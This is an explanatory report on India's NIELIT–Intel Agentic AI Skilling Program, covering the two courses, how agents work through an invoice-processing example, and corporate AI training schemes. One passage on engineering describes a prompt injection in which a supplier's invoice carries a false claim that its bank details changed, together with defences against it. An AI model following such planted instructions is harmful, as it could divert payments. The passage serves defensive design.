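# India's Agentic AI Skilling Program with Intel

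## What was launched, and by whom

The National Institute of Electronics and Information Technology (NIELIT) and Intel India launched the Agentic AI Skilling Program in New Delhi in early September 2026. NIELIT is a public training body under India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), and Intel India is the Indian arm of the American chipmaker. The program consists of two courses on AI agents, software that carries out a task over several steps instead of only answering a question. The first course, "Agentic AI for Everyone", uses tools that need no programming. The second, "Engineering Agentic AI Systems", is for people who want to build agents themselves.

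The launch came at a busy time for AI training in India. In his Independence Day speech on August 15, Prime Minister Narendra Modi set a target of training 10 million young Indians in AI within a year, which *AGI and India* (Seth, 2026) called ambitious. No public source links the two courses to that target, but most Indian readers would have heard about them in that context. Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of the courses, so any estimate of their effects has to rely on evidence about similar training, the agents themselves, and the job market.

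### The launch

NIELIT and Intel India presented the courses at a National Leadership Dialogue titled "Preparing the Future Workforce for the Agentic AI Era", held at the India Habitat Centre in New Delhi. Senior government representatives took part. The official release went out on September 3, 2026, and several outlets reprinted it that day, including Odisha Diary, under the title *NIELIT and Intel India Organized National Leadership Dialogue and Launched Agentic AI* (2026). The meeting took place on that date or shortly before.

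Vajiram & Ravi, a company that coaches candidates for India's civil-service examinations, outlines the courses in its study note *Agentic AI Skilling Program*, which is based on a release from the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office. Agentic AI for Everyone introduces workflow automation and agents. Learners also design and govern agent systems on no-code platforms, which let them assemble software from visual blocks and plain-language instructions. Engineering Agentic AI Systems covers designing, building and deploying agents, using both no-code platforms and code.

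The program's stated aim is to widen access to "industry-aligned" learning about agentic AI (AI systems made of one or more agents) and to contribute to a "future-ready AI talent ecosystem". NIELIT and Intel India could meet the first half by opening the courses and letting people in, whether or not those who finish then work better or find jobs. Vajiram & Ravi report no target number of learners and no deadline, so it is hard to say what would count as the program falling short.

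### What "beyond generative AI" means

The program aims to "move beyond generative AI" and teach people to use AI agents and multi-agent systems, according to Business Today's *Indian govt launches Agentic AI Skilling Program with Intel to prepare workforce* (2026).

Generative AI produces text, images or code in response to a request. An AI agent is software in which an AI model works toward a goal over several steps, using tools and responding to results. In most current agents, a large language model, which is an AI model trained on large amounts of text, interprets requests and chooses actions.

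Suppose a shopkeeper in Patna needs two hundred school notebooks. With generative AI, the shopkeeper gets a draft email to suppliers and does everything else by hand. An agent with access to the shop's email and accounts could send the message, read the replies, compare prices, write again to a supplier who left out the delivery charge, and prepare an order for the shopkeeper to approve. In a multi-agent system, several agents divide the task and pass work to one another. One might collect the quotes while another checks them against the shop's bank balance. Orchestration is the logic that determines which agent or step runs next and what information it receives.

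Vajiram & Ravi break an agent's work into five stages. The agent gathers information (perception), uses a large language model to work out what it means (reasoning), sets out steps toward the goal (planning), carries out a step (action), and checks whether the step worked (reflection). It then repeats the cycle. In the shop, the agent reads the suppliers' replies during perception and catches the missing delivery charge during reflection.

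Their account slightly overstates the technology in places. They write that agentic AI can set goals, but usually a person sets the goal and the agent divides it into smaller steps. They also write that the AI learns from its results, which is true only in a limited sense. In most agents the model does not change, and the software adds each result to the text the model receives at the next step. An agent can therefore correct its course within a task and still repeat the same mistake next week, unless its builder has given it lasting memory. They also describe agents as machine learning models, but the model is only one component. Most of what an engineer has to build is the tools, permissions, memory and orchestration around it.

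So "beyond" is slightly misleading, because the kind of model that drafts the shopkeeper's email also drives the agent. The difference is that software can act on the model's output with no person in between, so an error can mean a mistaken order that costs money rather than a clumsy draft that takes a minute to edit. After a roundtable at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Digital India, the government's portal for its digital programs, described the same shift from systems that support human decisions to agents that execute complex tasks for companies. The discussion focused largely on safety, accountability, cybersecurity and public trust, which may be why the no-code course covers governing agents as well as designing them.

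### NIELIT and its ministry

NIELIT, formerly the DOEACC Society, is legally an autonomous scientific society under MeitY's administrative control, according to NIELIT's *Introduction*. Its autonomy is limited, since ministry leaders chair its governing bodies. NIELIT's *30th Annual Report* (2026), which covers the year to March 2025, lists the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, as chair of the Governing Council and the ministry's secretary, S. Krishnan, as chair of the Management Board. The director general, Madan Mohan Tripathi, heads the institute and sits on both bodies. Business Today's headline is therefore fair in crediting the "Indian govt" with the launch.

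NIELIT teaches courses, accredits other institutes to teach them, and is a national examination body that has examined more than 10 million candidates. It can therefore write the syllabus for a new short course, teach the course and examine the students itself. Since July 2024 it has also been a "deemed-to-be university", a status that lets it award degrees, though its first programs enrolled only 159 students and 19 doctoral candidates.

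NIELIT's physical network is large and unevenly spread. It has 56 centers of its own, up from 31 before April 2014, and 22 of them are in the eight states of the North-East, a region with about 4% of India's people. The network also includes more than 700 accredited institutes and some 8,500 "facilitation centers" for basic digital courses. The annual report's table by state puts 407 of 753 accredited IT institutes, and close to half of all the facilitation centers, in Uttar Pradesh. A course that runs only in NIELIT's own centers would reach quite different people from one that runs through the accredited institutes, and an online course might reach yet another group.

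In 2024–25 NIELIT counted 1,032,970 people trained. Most of this was brief or elementary:

| Type of course | People trained, 2024–25 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term skill courses | 494,564 | 48% |
| Digital competency programs | 414,599 | 40% |
| Long-term skill courses | 120,533 | 12% |
| Degrees and diplomas | 3,274 | 0.3% |

These figures cover every subject NIELIT teaches, from basic computer use to chip design. Modi's target of 10 million people in a year, for AI alone, is nearly ten times the total, so NIELIT could train only a fraction of them even if it taught nothing but AI.

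NIELIT's accounts also bear on whether the new courses are likely to be free. Its income for the year was about 4.75 billion rupees, and grants and subsidies made up less than 1% of it. Fees and subscriptions brought in 1.28 billion, sales and services 1.39 billion, and projects 1.17 billion. Some of the project money presumably comes from government too, but the institute mostly supports itself, and it ended the year with a surplus of around 650 million rupees.

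AI has become a larger part of NIELIT's work. Tripathi told The Interview World at an industry conference in 2025 that NIELIT had set up 28 AI labs, from Kashmir to Chennai, where students work on local problems. (NIELIT's website lists labs at 27 centers.) He also described an online platform with more than 100 courses, computing resources for students and a multilingual chatbot. He said companies helped write the courses, which follow the National Skills Qualifications Framework, India's official system of vocational levels. Asked how NIELIT balances AI adoption against job losses, he said that wider disruption may be outside its control and that its responsibility is to equip people with skills. That is a fair account of what a training body can do, but it doesn't address whether skills are what the people affected lack most.

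### Intel India's part

Intel India's legal name is Intel Technology India Pvt. Ltd. Hindustan Times' *‘Apps are critical in defining AI PC value’* (2026) notes that its president, Gokul V. Subramaniam, is also a vice president of Intel Corporation's Client Computing Group, the division responsible for personal computer chips. The same article mentions "headless AI agent boxes", machines for running agents without a screen, among the products in Intel's next phase of chip design. Intel therefore has a commercial reason to want more people building and using agents. This is a reason to read the company's own statements about the courses with some care, though not a criticism of the courses themselves.

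Intel India's contribution to the program is unclear. Vajiram & Ravi write only that NIELIT launched it "in collaboration with Intel India", and do not say who wrote the material, who teaches it or who pays. In mid-2023 NIELIT announced a training program for teachers of its AI Development Associate course, which it ran with Intel India. The partners may have kept to that pattern, with Intel India supplying material and training the instructors, and NIELIT supplying the classrooms, the learners and the certificate, but this is a guess.

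The two organizations have other ties. Shweta Khurana, a director at Intel for Asia Pacific and Japan, is one of six outside experts whom Tripathi, as vice-chancellor, nominates to the Academic Council of NIELIT's university. Digital India lists NIELIT among the partners in the AI Impact Festival, which Intel hosted in the run-up to the February 2026 summit. Both also work with other partners. Intel India signed a memorandum on AI skills with the IndiaAI Mission, the government's national AI program, in May 2025, according to Daily Excelsior's *Intel India, IndiaAI Mission collaborate to bolster AI capabilities and skilling*. Three weeks after the September launch, Intel India signed another with NAMTECH, an engineering institute backed by a steel company, as Odisha Diary's *NAMTECH and Intel India Sign MoU to Build India’s Semiconductor and AI* (2026) reported. NIELIT has agreements with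 Microsoft and others, and People Matters' *From AI to Semiconductors* quotes Vaishnaw calling for a list of 500 industry partners.

### What is public and what is not

The courses' names and broad content, the partners and the general aim are public, but someone deciding whether to enroll would need more. Vajiram & Ravi give no fee, length, language of teaching, entry requirement, certificate or start date for either course, and no budget or enrollment target for the program. They also don't name the speakers at the Dialogue. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public prospectus for either course, no enrollment count and no follow-up announcement. It is also unclear whether the courses are included in the national skills framework, which could affect how much employers value a certificate.

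This is unusual for NIELIT, which tends to publish such details for each course. For example, the prospectus for its *Online Internship in Agentic AI* names a coordinator and sets out eleven modules. The eight-week internship began on July 1, 2026, so NIELIT was teaching people to build agents before the September launch. It cost 1,000 rupees including tax and was open to anyone studying for an undergraduate degree or above. Students earned a certificate by completing a small project.

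NIELIT's *Agentic AI* is a free two-hour online course with no entry requirement. Seven of its twelve topics are about chatbots. The prospectus for NIELIT's AI Development Associate course specifies 570 hours, including 240 for a project or on-the-job training. That course is open to people who have finished twelfth grade.

All three are NIELIT courses in AI, and the longest takes 285 times as many hours as the shortest. The word "skilling" covers all of them, so the length of the new courses is probably the most important missing fact. If Agentic AI for Everyone resembles the two-hour course, it is an awareness session, and there is no reason to expect it to raise anyone's wages. If it is closer to the internship, with a project at the end, it is worth asking whether it changes what people can do at work.

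Anyone who searches for the NIELIT course's fee may also find the fee for a different course with the same name. EICTA, IIT Kanpur, an academy at one of India's leading engineering institutes, offers its own *Agentic AI for Everyone* online. That course runs for 20 hours and costs 6,000 rupees plus tax, and its third batch had a start date of October 10, 2026. No one has announced any other connection between the two courses.

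## What the two courses teach

The courses have no public syllabus, and the fullest account of their content is a short list of topics in the study note by Vajiram & Ravi. But the topics are standard in the field, so it is possible to explain what someone who learned them would know. Similar courses give a rough idea of how long learning them takes.

### The published topics

Agentic AI for Everyone covers workflow automation, single agents and multi-agent systems. The partners present all three as ways to raise productivity, change how businesses run and support decisions. Learners practice designing and governing these systems. In an office, governing would mean deciding what the software may do without approval, who approves everything else, and who checks the records afterward.

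Engineering Agentic AI Systems covers agent architecture, tool integration, orchestration, memory and deployment. Learners work with no-code platforms, low-code platforms (visual blocks plus short scripts) and code-based frameworks (libraries of ready-made parts for programmers). The stated goal is "production-ready" software, which a business could leave running with real customers and money.

Both courses use no-code platforms, so they may overlap more than their titles suggest. It is a little odd that only the no-code course's description mentions governance, and that the engineering topics include neither testing nor security. The instructors may well cover testing and security under deployment, and they would need to, because both take up much of the work of building an agent that a business can trust.

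Agents are a new subject for the partnership. Intel's *AI for Future Workforce*, the program behind the partners' earlier AI Development Associate course, lists programming, data science, computer vision and large language models among its skills, but not agents.

### How an agent works through a task

If an office ordered 45 chairs but received an invoice for 50, an agent would handle the invoice in a loop. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this loop as observing, thinking, acting and observing again.

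In each turn of the loop, the software around the model first puts together a prompt with the agent's instructions, the text of the invoice, a list of the tools the agent may use, and a record of any earlier steps. The model replies with the next step, often after writing out some reasoning. Here the sensible next step is to look up the order.

The model only produces text, so it can't look anything up by itself. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) explains that the model writes a short request in a fixed format, typically JSON, a common way of writing labeled data. The request might be `{"tool": "find_order", "order_number": "4417"}`. An ordinary program reads it, searches the purchasing system and adds the result to the next prompt. Tool integration means building these connections and describing them clearly enough for the model to use them correctly.

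That work requires attention to detail. *Building effective agents*, a guide first published in December 2024 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a coding agent that made mistakes with file locations after it left the folder where it started. The engineers changed the tool to accept only complete file paths, and the mistakes stopped. They spent more time on the tools than on the overall prompt. The invoice office would have a similar problem with invoice numbers, since two suppliers can each send an invoice numbered 17. Requiring the supplier's name as well as the number removes most of the risk of confusing them.

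*Trustworthy Domain-Specific AI for Structured Knowledge Retrieval and Reasoning* (2026) describes the same cycle in symbols. At step t, a policy π(cₜ, mₜ) builds the prompt from the current context cₜ and whatever the agent has retrieved from memory, mₜ. The model chooses an action aₜ, and the environment, which is everything outside the agent, returns a new observation oₜ₊₁. The agent then stores the earlier observation oₜ, its reasoning, the action aₜ and the outcome oₜ₊₁ together. In the chair example, these are the invoice for 50, the decision to check the order, the search, and the order for 45. With these in the next prompt, the model can request the delivery record.

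But an observation can be wrong. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) treats the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model of acting when only part of the situation is visible. For example, the agent can read a delivery record that shows 45 chairs, but it can't see the storeroom, which may hold 50 because somebody miscounted. So the agent should ask about the difference, which is safer than reducing the payment.

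*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of memory. The first is the text the model is currently reading, which here includes the invoice and the search results. The second is a separate store that can hold more material for the length of a session, such as a long contract from which the software retrieves only the relevant pages. The third is a long-term store that lasts between sessions and could hold the fact that this supplier often bills before the final delivery. The fourth, procedural memory, consists of learned patterns for using the tools. If the supplier takes three days to answer a question about the chairs, the agent needs memory that lasts between sessions to avoid starting over.

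The agent also needs a way to finish. Usually the model finishes by writing a final answer instead of another tool request. But *Natural Language Processing* (2026), a teaching text, warns that on complicated tasks an agent may repeat the same steps or spend too many steps refining its plan. Developers therefore set limits outside the model. Anthropic mentions a maximum number of cycles, and checkpoints where the agent waits for a person. In the chairs example, the agent might stop after eight tool calls, or as soon as a message to the supplier is ready for someone to approve.

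"Agent architecture", the first topic in the engineering course, presumably means choosing and arranging these parts. Researchers have no single list of them. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) names four capabilities (reasoning, memory, planning and tool use), while *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* uses six broader categories that also include the agent's environment and evaluation. The lists differ mostly in their labels, and a learner who understands the loop could follow either.

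### Who decides what happens next

The office could fix the order of the steps in advance or let the model choose the steps as it goes. Anthropic calls the fixed version a workflow and reserves the word "agent" for systems in which the model directs the process. The term "orchestration" covers both. Agentic AI for Everyone includes both and lists workflow automation first, which seems the right order for beginners.

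Anthropic recommends the simplest design that works. Often one well-prepared request to a model is enough. Workflows suit tasks with predictable steps, while agents suit tasks where the number of steps can't be predicted. Agents also cost more and respond more slowly. Anthropic earns money when customers use its models more, so its advice to use them less is somewhat more credible.

The same guide describes several common patterns, all of which the invoice office could use. In prompt chaining, one request to a model extracts the figures from an invoice and the next works on the result, with a check in between. Routing sends electricity bills to one process and invoices for goods to another. With parallelization, two separate requests read the same total and the software flags any difference. An evaluator can review a draft letter and send it back for improvement. For an odd case, such as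 a supplier who has merged five orders into one bill, a central model can divide up the work as it goes and assign the parts to other models.

In a multi-agent system, each agent has its own instructions, tools and loop. The agents are often the same model with different prompts and tools. According to *Natural Language Processing*, a supervising agent's prompt contains the rules for distributing tasks and the format in which the other agents must reply. Other designs have less central control, and *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) classifies designs partly by how centralized they are.

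Dividing the work among several agents helps with some tasks much more than others. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents*, a later guide for companies, cites internal research in which multi-agent systems outperformed single agents by 90.2% on complex tasks with several independent lines of inquiry. The figure comes from a company assessing its own kind of product. Checking one invoice is also a different sort of task, because most steps depend on the one before and several agents would have little to do at once. A better reason to use several agents in the office is to keep their permissions separate.

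### The invoice office, built twice

The office and all its figures are made up, but they make it easier to see what each course would have to teach. On a no-code platform, the first version could be a workflow of five blocks:

1. An email with an attachment arrives in the invoices mailbox and starts the workflow.
2. A model reads the attachment and fills in set fields, including the supplier, the order number, the items, the total and the bank account.
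3. The platform finds the order in a spreadsheet and compares it with the fields.
4. A staff member sees the invoice next to the comparison and approves or rejects it.
5. The platform adds an approved invoice to the payment list and files the attachment.

Only the second block uses a model. The chair invoice fails the comparison in the third block, and the staff member sees the mismatch and calls the supplier. Building this takes patience and some knowledge of how the office works, but no programming. Governing it means setting rules, such as that a manager must approve anything above 100,000 rupees, or that nobody may both change a supplier's bank account and approve that supplier's invoice.

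Suppose 170 of the 200 invoices match their orders and take half a minute each to approve, while the other 30 need ten minutes each of searching and phoning. The staff member spends 85 minutes a week on the matching invoices and 300 minutes on the rest. The workflow has removed most of the typing, but nearly four-fifths of the remaining time goes to the 15% of invoices that don't match. An agent might help with those, because nobody knows in advance what the problem will be.

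The second version has three agents. A reading agent extracts the fields from each invoice and drafts a request for a clearer copy if the scan is illegible. A matching agent compares the invoice with the order. If they differ, it searches delivery records and old emails until it can explain the difference or reaches its limit. A payment agent looks for duplicates and prepares the payment, which a person still has to approve. With the chairs, the matching agent finds that the office ordered 45 and received 45. It drafts a request for a corrected invoice of 108,000 rupees and waits for a staff member to read it. If this cuts the time spent on 20 of the 30 difficult invoices from ten minutes each to two, the office saves another 160 minutes a week.

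More decisions by a model also mean more chances for a mistake. If, for illustration, the model gets each decision right 99% of the time, a workflow that makes one such decision per invoice gets about two of the 200 invoices wrong each week. If the three agents make ten decisions on every invoice, the chance that all ten are right is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, so about 19 invoices contain at least one mistake. If the office keeps the workflow for the 170 simple invoices and uses the agents only for the 30 difficult ones, about five invoices contain a mistake.

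This arithmetic assumes that mistakes are independent and never caught, and neither assumption is quite true. An agent that reads the result of each step can correct some of its own errors, but *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* notes that small deviations at each step can build up into large ones. The mixed design still looks better than using agents for everything, and a learner needs to understand workflows to see why.

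### What an engineer has to add

The three agents might work well in a demonstration with ten tidy invoices, but an engineer has to add much more to run them every week, starting with permissions. Some tool calls, such as sending money, cannot be undone. The matching agent should therefore have no access to payments, and the payment agent should be able to prepare a transfer but not release it. The engineer should enforce these limits in the software, because a model can fail to follow an instruction in its prompt.

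Security is harder, because an outsider writes every invoice. A dishonest supplier could add a line saying that its bank details have changed and the office has already verified them. The survey of security threats points out that software usually returns tool results to the model without marking how far to trust them, so the model may treat the line as an instruction. The engineer can keep the approved bank accounts in a record that no agent can edit, and have ordinary code compare the account numbers. Agents can also pass errors to one another. If the reading agent misreads 108,000 as 180,000, the others will use the wrong total unless they can check the original document.

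The system also has to track each invoice's status so that if the server restarts on Wednesday afternoon, the agents don't pay that morning's invoices again. The engineer stores the status outside the model and makes the payment tool refuse any invoice number it has already processed for that supplier. This record-keeping is part of what "memory" means in a working system, and it involves more database work than AI work.

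A programmer can often trace a fault in ordinary software to a particular line of code. To find the cause of an agent's mistake, as Anthropic explains in its later guide, the engineer needs to see the prompts, the material the software retrieved and the sequence of decisions the model made, so the system must log all of these. The engineer also needs a test set, perhaps 500 of last year's invoices with known outcomes, to run again after every change to a prompt, a tool or the model. Deployment then requires passwords, spending limits, alerts, and a way for staff to carry on by hand when the purchasing system is down.

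Frameworks provide many of these parts ready-made, which is a good reason to teach them. But according to Anthropic, they can hide the underlying prompts and make faults harder to trace, and wrong assumptions about what a framework does are a common source of error. Anthropic suggests that developers start by calling the model directly. A course that went straight to frameworks might teach people to assemble an agent from a tutorial but not to repair it.

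### What earlier courses fit into their time

Judging by their prospectuses, either of NIELIT's two earlier courses on agents could teach someone what an agent is, but probably not how to build the five-block workflow. The two-hour *Agentic AI* has aims nearly as ambitious as those of Engineering Agentic AI Systems. NIELIT promises the skills to "design, build, and deploy intelligent agents", but the four modules on agents take up perhaps 40 minutes, and the one demonstration is of a chatbot. Intel's *Foundations of Agentic AI* takes 30 minutes and has more modest aims. It covers the history of agentic AI, how it differs from generative AI, and a case study of Intel's own chip design.

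The eight-week online internship goes much further. NIELIT bases it on LangChain, a framework for connecting language models to data and other software, and LangGraph, a related framework that represents an agent as a graph. Each node is a step, each edge leads to a possible next step, and the software records the current state. Students learn to make a model produce JSON, the format used for tool requests. They also learn retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. It finds them by converting text into lists of numbers called embeddings, which are similar for passages with similar meanings. Later modules cover short-term and long-term memory, steps that run in parallel, and human-in-the-loop designs, where the agent waits for a person's approval, as the invoice office's agents do.

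The internship already teaches architecture, orchestration and memory, three of the five topics in Engineering Agentic AI Systems. The internship's objectives also include tool integration, multi-agent workflows and deployment, but the detailed syllabus has no entry for them. The tenth module has "Production Agents" in its title, but its topics are all about memory and streaming (showing a reply as the model writes it). Instructors may cover the missing subjects in the final project. If they don't, the new engineering course could add most by teaching tools and deployment.

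Outside NIELIT, EICTA, IIT Kanpur runs a separate course of its own called *Agentic AI for Everyone*. Over 20 hours, learners use Google's products to build one assistant that reads email, organizes files, updates spreadsheets and writes reports, which is fairly close to the invoice workflow. The same academy's *Generative AI and Workflow Automation using n8n* has 90 hours of live teaching over 30 days and costs 7,999 rupees. It uses n8n, a platform for automating workflows, and assumes no programming background.

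| Course | Time | Practical work |
|---|---|---|
| Intel, *Foundations of Agentic AI* | 30 minutes | None listed |
| NIELIT, *Agentic AI* | 2 hours | A chatbot demonstration |
| EICTA, IIT Kanpur, *Agentic AI for Everyone* | 20 hours | One office assistant |
| EICTA, IIT Kanpur, *Generative AI and Workflow Automation using n8n* | 90 hours | Three projects, one of them multi-agent |
| NIELIT, *Online Internship in Agentic AI* | 8 weeks, hours not stated | One project |

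These descriptions come from the providers and list course content, so they don't show what students can do afterward. The half-hour and two-hour courses explain agents, the 20-hour course has each learner build something simple, and only the 90-hour course includes a multi-agent project. NIELIT's no-code course would probably need about 20 hours to give real practice in designing and governing workflows. It would need more for learners to build multi-agent systems as well as hear about them.

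Learners also need a place to practice after a course ends. Advanced agent features in India mostly require paid plans, which typically cost 1,500 to 4,000 rupees a month, according to *Explained* (Kanchwala, 2026). Even one month of the cheapest plan costs more than NIELIT charges for the whole internship. Free or open-source tools would avoid this expense, but NIELIT and Intel India haven't named the platforms the new courses use.

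The engineering course's content depends heavily on who can enroll. NIIT (2025), a private training company with a name similar to NIELIT's, limits its Building Agentic AI Systems program to developers who know a modern programming language. NIELIT's internship has no such requirement, and part of its fourth module covers conditional statements and loops, which new programmers learn early. If Engineering Agentic AI Systems also admits beginners, it will have to teach the same basics before deployment.

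## Intel and other companies in Indian AI training

NIELIT and Intel India haven't said who chose the tools for the new courses, so Intel's earlier programs are the best guide to the likely effects of its involvement. Intel has worked with the Indian government on AI training since at least 2020. The partners often announce targets, but published results are rare.

### Intel's agreements with public bodies

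The early programs were for schools. In 2020 Intel India and the National e-Governance Division (NeGD), which is part of MeitY, started Responsible AI for Youth in government schools. According to NeGD, they followed it with YUVAi, for classes 8 to 12.

In February 2025 Intel India launched a short online module for young adults called "AI for Entrepreneurship", this time working with a different ministry, the skills ministry, and its National Skill Development Corporation (NSDC). The goal was to train 100,000 learners by 2025, according to Storyboard18's *India partners with Intel to train 1 lakh youth in AI* (2025). The module explains basic AI concepts and business strategy, and learners receive a certificate with the names of Intel and the public bodies on it. Intel had added self-paced lessons on "Entrepreneurship with AI" to its student festival four months earlier, so the module may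 be much the same material on a government website. The deadline has passed, and there seems to be no public count of how many people started or finished the module.

The memorandum that Intel India and the IndiaAI Mission signed in May 2025 is broader and vaguer. TelecomTalk lists four programs. YuvaAI teaches AI skills to school and college students, StartupAI offers young companies technology and mentors, and IndiaAI Dialogues are for public-sector leaders. The fourth would bring Bhashini, the government's translation system, to remote classrooms on "AI PCs", whose chips can run AI models on the machine itself.

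TelecomTalk gives no target for any of the four. The only result it reports comes from the mission's chief executive, Abhishek Singh, who said the partnership with Intel had helped train "thousands of students in the basics of AI". He said this when the partners announced the memorandum, so he must have been referring to earlier work. *IndiaAI Data Labs Network*, a policy review by Shine, gives a higher figure of more than 50,000 students trained under Intel's coaches in a program called YUVA AI for All. Shine doesn't define "trained", which could mean anything from one afternoon to a full term.

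In November 2025 Intel hosted the two-day AI Impact Festival, with NIELIT as an organizing partner. According to Free Press Journal, the festival included a session on the move to agentic AI, ten months before the partners launched the courses. NIELIT's *AI Impact Festival 2025* (2025) reports that NIELIT students also showed projects on safety, accessibility and legal support. A festival has no training target, and selected projects show little about what the average student learned.

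### The data lab in Delhi

The closest precedent for the new courses is a lab that NIELIT and Intel built together. In May 2023, they were developing the first "IndiaAI Data Lab" at NIELIT's East Delhi office with MeitY and the computer maker HP, according to NIELIT's *Sh. Abhishek Singh, IAS, CEO, NeGD,MeitY along with Dr. M. M. Tripathi* (2023). This is probably the lab at NIELIT's Karkardooma center, whose progress MeitY's secretary praised at the 2025 festival.

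In a reply to parliament, *IndiaAI Mission* (2024), MeitY called the Delhi lab a reference point for the equipment in labs planned for smaller cities. Labs at 27 other NIELIT centers followed, and the government now plans 570 in all, most of them in vocational institutes and polytechnics, according to Skill Reporter's *543 AI Labs To Be Established in ITIs and Polytechnics*.

The 27 labs have a modest target of 10,800 trainees over three years, or about 133 a year for each lab, according to NIELIT's *India AI Labs*. IndiaAI lists four courses of 90 to 120 hours each, covering data annotation (labeling examples for AI models to learn from), data curation, and the foundations of AI and data science. Shine counted 31 open labs, including the model lab in Delhi and three in partnership with Intel, but found no clear figures on whether anyone had completed a course.

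### Salesforce and Amazon

Salesforce, an American company that sells software for managing customers, joined the Yuva AI Bharat training program in November 2025. SmartBridge, an Indian training company, leads the program with support from the IndiaAI Mission. Salesforce (2025) committed to teaching 100,000 people by the end of 2026 through Trailhead, its free learning website. Learners work toward Salesforce's "Agentblazer Champion" credential and get some exposure to Agentforce, the company's product for building agents.

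Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, is working with NSDC and the training company Cultus Education on a scheme that the skills ministry announced in August 2026. TelecomTalk (2026) describes two levels, both entirely online. The first offers basic lessons to 150,000 people. The second offers 10,000 people a place in AWS re/Start, a free job-training program taught by instructors.

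| Scheme | Target | Content | Tools and credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, AI for Entrepreneurship | 100,000 by 2025 | AI concepts, business strategy | No product named; joint certificate from Intel and public bodies |
| Salesforce, Yuva AI Bharat | 100,000 by end of 2026 | AI in business applications | Trailhead and Agentforce; Salesforce credential |
| Amazon, basic level | 150,000 | AI and cloud concepts | Amazon's online lessons |
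| Amazon, re/Start | 10,000 | Programming, networking, security, databases | Practical labs; AWS certification |

Amazon's scheme may reach only 150,000 different people, rather than the 160,000 its two numbers add up to, because people start with the basic lessons and those who show they are ready can move on to re/Start. At most one in fifteen of them would get the training meant to lead to a job. Amazon and its partners also promise re/Start graduates access to interviews with employers, which neither Intel's module nor the Salesforce program appears to offer.

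The schemes differ in how much of what they teach is useful elsewhere. When Amazon (2021) brought re/Start to India, the syllabus included Linux and Python, which are the same on any company's servers, but the final exam was Amazon's own. Salesforce's program is more closely tied to one product, although building an agent in Agentforce presumably teaches something about agents in general.

### The case for company partners

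A good reason to involve companies is that agents change faster than public syllabuses. None of the four courses in the NIELIT labs is about agents, and the next modules IndiaAI has planned are on fields such as agriculture and health care. A company that sells agent software already has to keep its lessons current for paying customers, and can let students use them at little extra cost. This argument applies better to Salesforce than to Intel, whose main expertise is in chips, though Intel has some experience of using agents in its own chip design.

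Companies can also save the public money on teaching material. Trailhead is free, and in 2021 Amazon covered the exam fee for re/Start students, but the labs still need public money for rooms and equipment. By Shine's figures, each of the 27 NIELIT labs can receive about 6.9 million rupees of public support over three years. If every lab draws the full amount and meets its training target, that comes to roughly 17,000 rupees per trainee. The true cost per trainee is lower because some of the equipment will outlast the first three years.

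Companies and the government help each other reach more learners. Salesforce says more than 3,000 Indian colleges use Trailhead, and EdTechReview reported that Intel India's president, Gokul Subramaniam, credited the skills ministry with giving the entrepreneurship module "scale" and "reach". But reach on a free website mostly means registrations. TelecomLive's *Only 13% of 2.3 lakh enrolled learners in govt’s AI courses certified* reports that about 13% of the people enrolled in a set of the government's own AI courses had earned certificates.

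### Training future customers

The main objection is that companies use public training programs to prepare their own future customers. According to Patel (2026) in *AWS's Massive $12.7 Billion India Bet*, Amazon plans to invest $12.7 billion in Indian cloud infrastructure by 2030. It will need people who know how to use that infrastructure.

This isn't necessarily bad for learners, because businesses that already run on Amazon's cloud have to hire people who understand it, and knowing one popular product well may be worth more than knowing a little about five. It becomes a problem when a public body presents training in one product as training in the whole field, and learners then find that local employers use something else. Sponsors also have little reason to teach people when to do without their products. Most of the work in the invoice office, for example, needed only a simple workflow,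 and a company that earns money from every agent might not emphasize that.

Intel's position is different from that of Salesforce or Amazon. Someone who builds a workflow on a no-code platform usually never chooses a processor, so the course can't easily tie that person to Intel. Intel has more to gain from the institutions that buy computers for the students, and it says so fairly openly in its own documents. In *Career Tech Center*, a page about its training labs, Intel lists among its objectives to "build and showcase exemplary AI labs with AI PCs". It names the Delhi lab as the first of these centers and calls it a role model for more than 250 others, which the government would fund. Only procurement records would show whether the later labs bought machines with Intel chips.

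Other programs fit the same pattern. Chandigarh University opened an IndiaAI Data Lab with AI PCs in June 2026, and students in two of its data science degrees can earn Intel certificates every semester, according to SkillOutlook's *Chandigarh University Becomes India’s First Private University to Establish ‘IndiaAI Data Lab’* (2026). The Hans India reported that when a college in Manipal launched a lab under Intel Unnati, another Intel training program, Intel sent a national business manager whose job covers both Unnati and high-performance computing. In Intel's published list of winners from its 2025 worldwide student contest, the descriptions of four of the six top projects mention Intel technology, but the description of the Indian winner, a deepfake detector, does not.

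Intel's commercial interest in agents shows in some of its teaching material. One Intel course presents the company's Xeon server processors as a foundation for running agents on a large scale. If the engineering course borrowed heavily from that material, students would hear a lot about Xeon and perhaps little about the alternatives.

There is no sign so far that the training favors Intel's products. Vajiram & Ravi mention no Intel product in their description of the two NIELIT courses, and every topic they list could be taught on any company's chips. This is only weak evidence, because their note condenses an official release into a few lines and may have left out a product used in the classroom. Some of Intel's other training has no obvious connection to chip sales. For instance, Intel and the non-profit KATHA launched a data annotation course for 1,000 girls from underserved parts of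 Delhi, according to Lokmat Times' *Intel India, KATHA launch AI Data Annotation Course* (2025).

Intel's commercial interest looks real, but it seems more likely to affect which computers a lab buys than what a beginner learns about workflows. The engineering course carries more risk of commercial influence, because deploying an agent involves choosing its hardware and cloud services.

### Checking whether the skills transfer

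A list of the tools in each course would be the quickest check. NIELIT names the tools in its internship and EICTA, IIT Kanpur names those in its course, so prospective students can find out whether employers use them. The hardware requirements would also be informative. NIELIT recommends a computer with 4 gigabytes of memory for its two-hour course on agents, which is no more than an ordinary laptop has. Many agents call a model in a distant data center, so beginners rarely need an AI PC, and a requirement for one in the new no-code course would be worth questioning.

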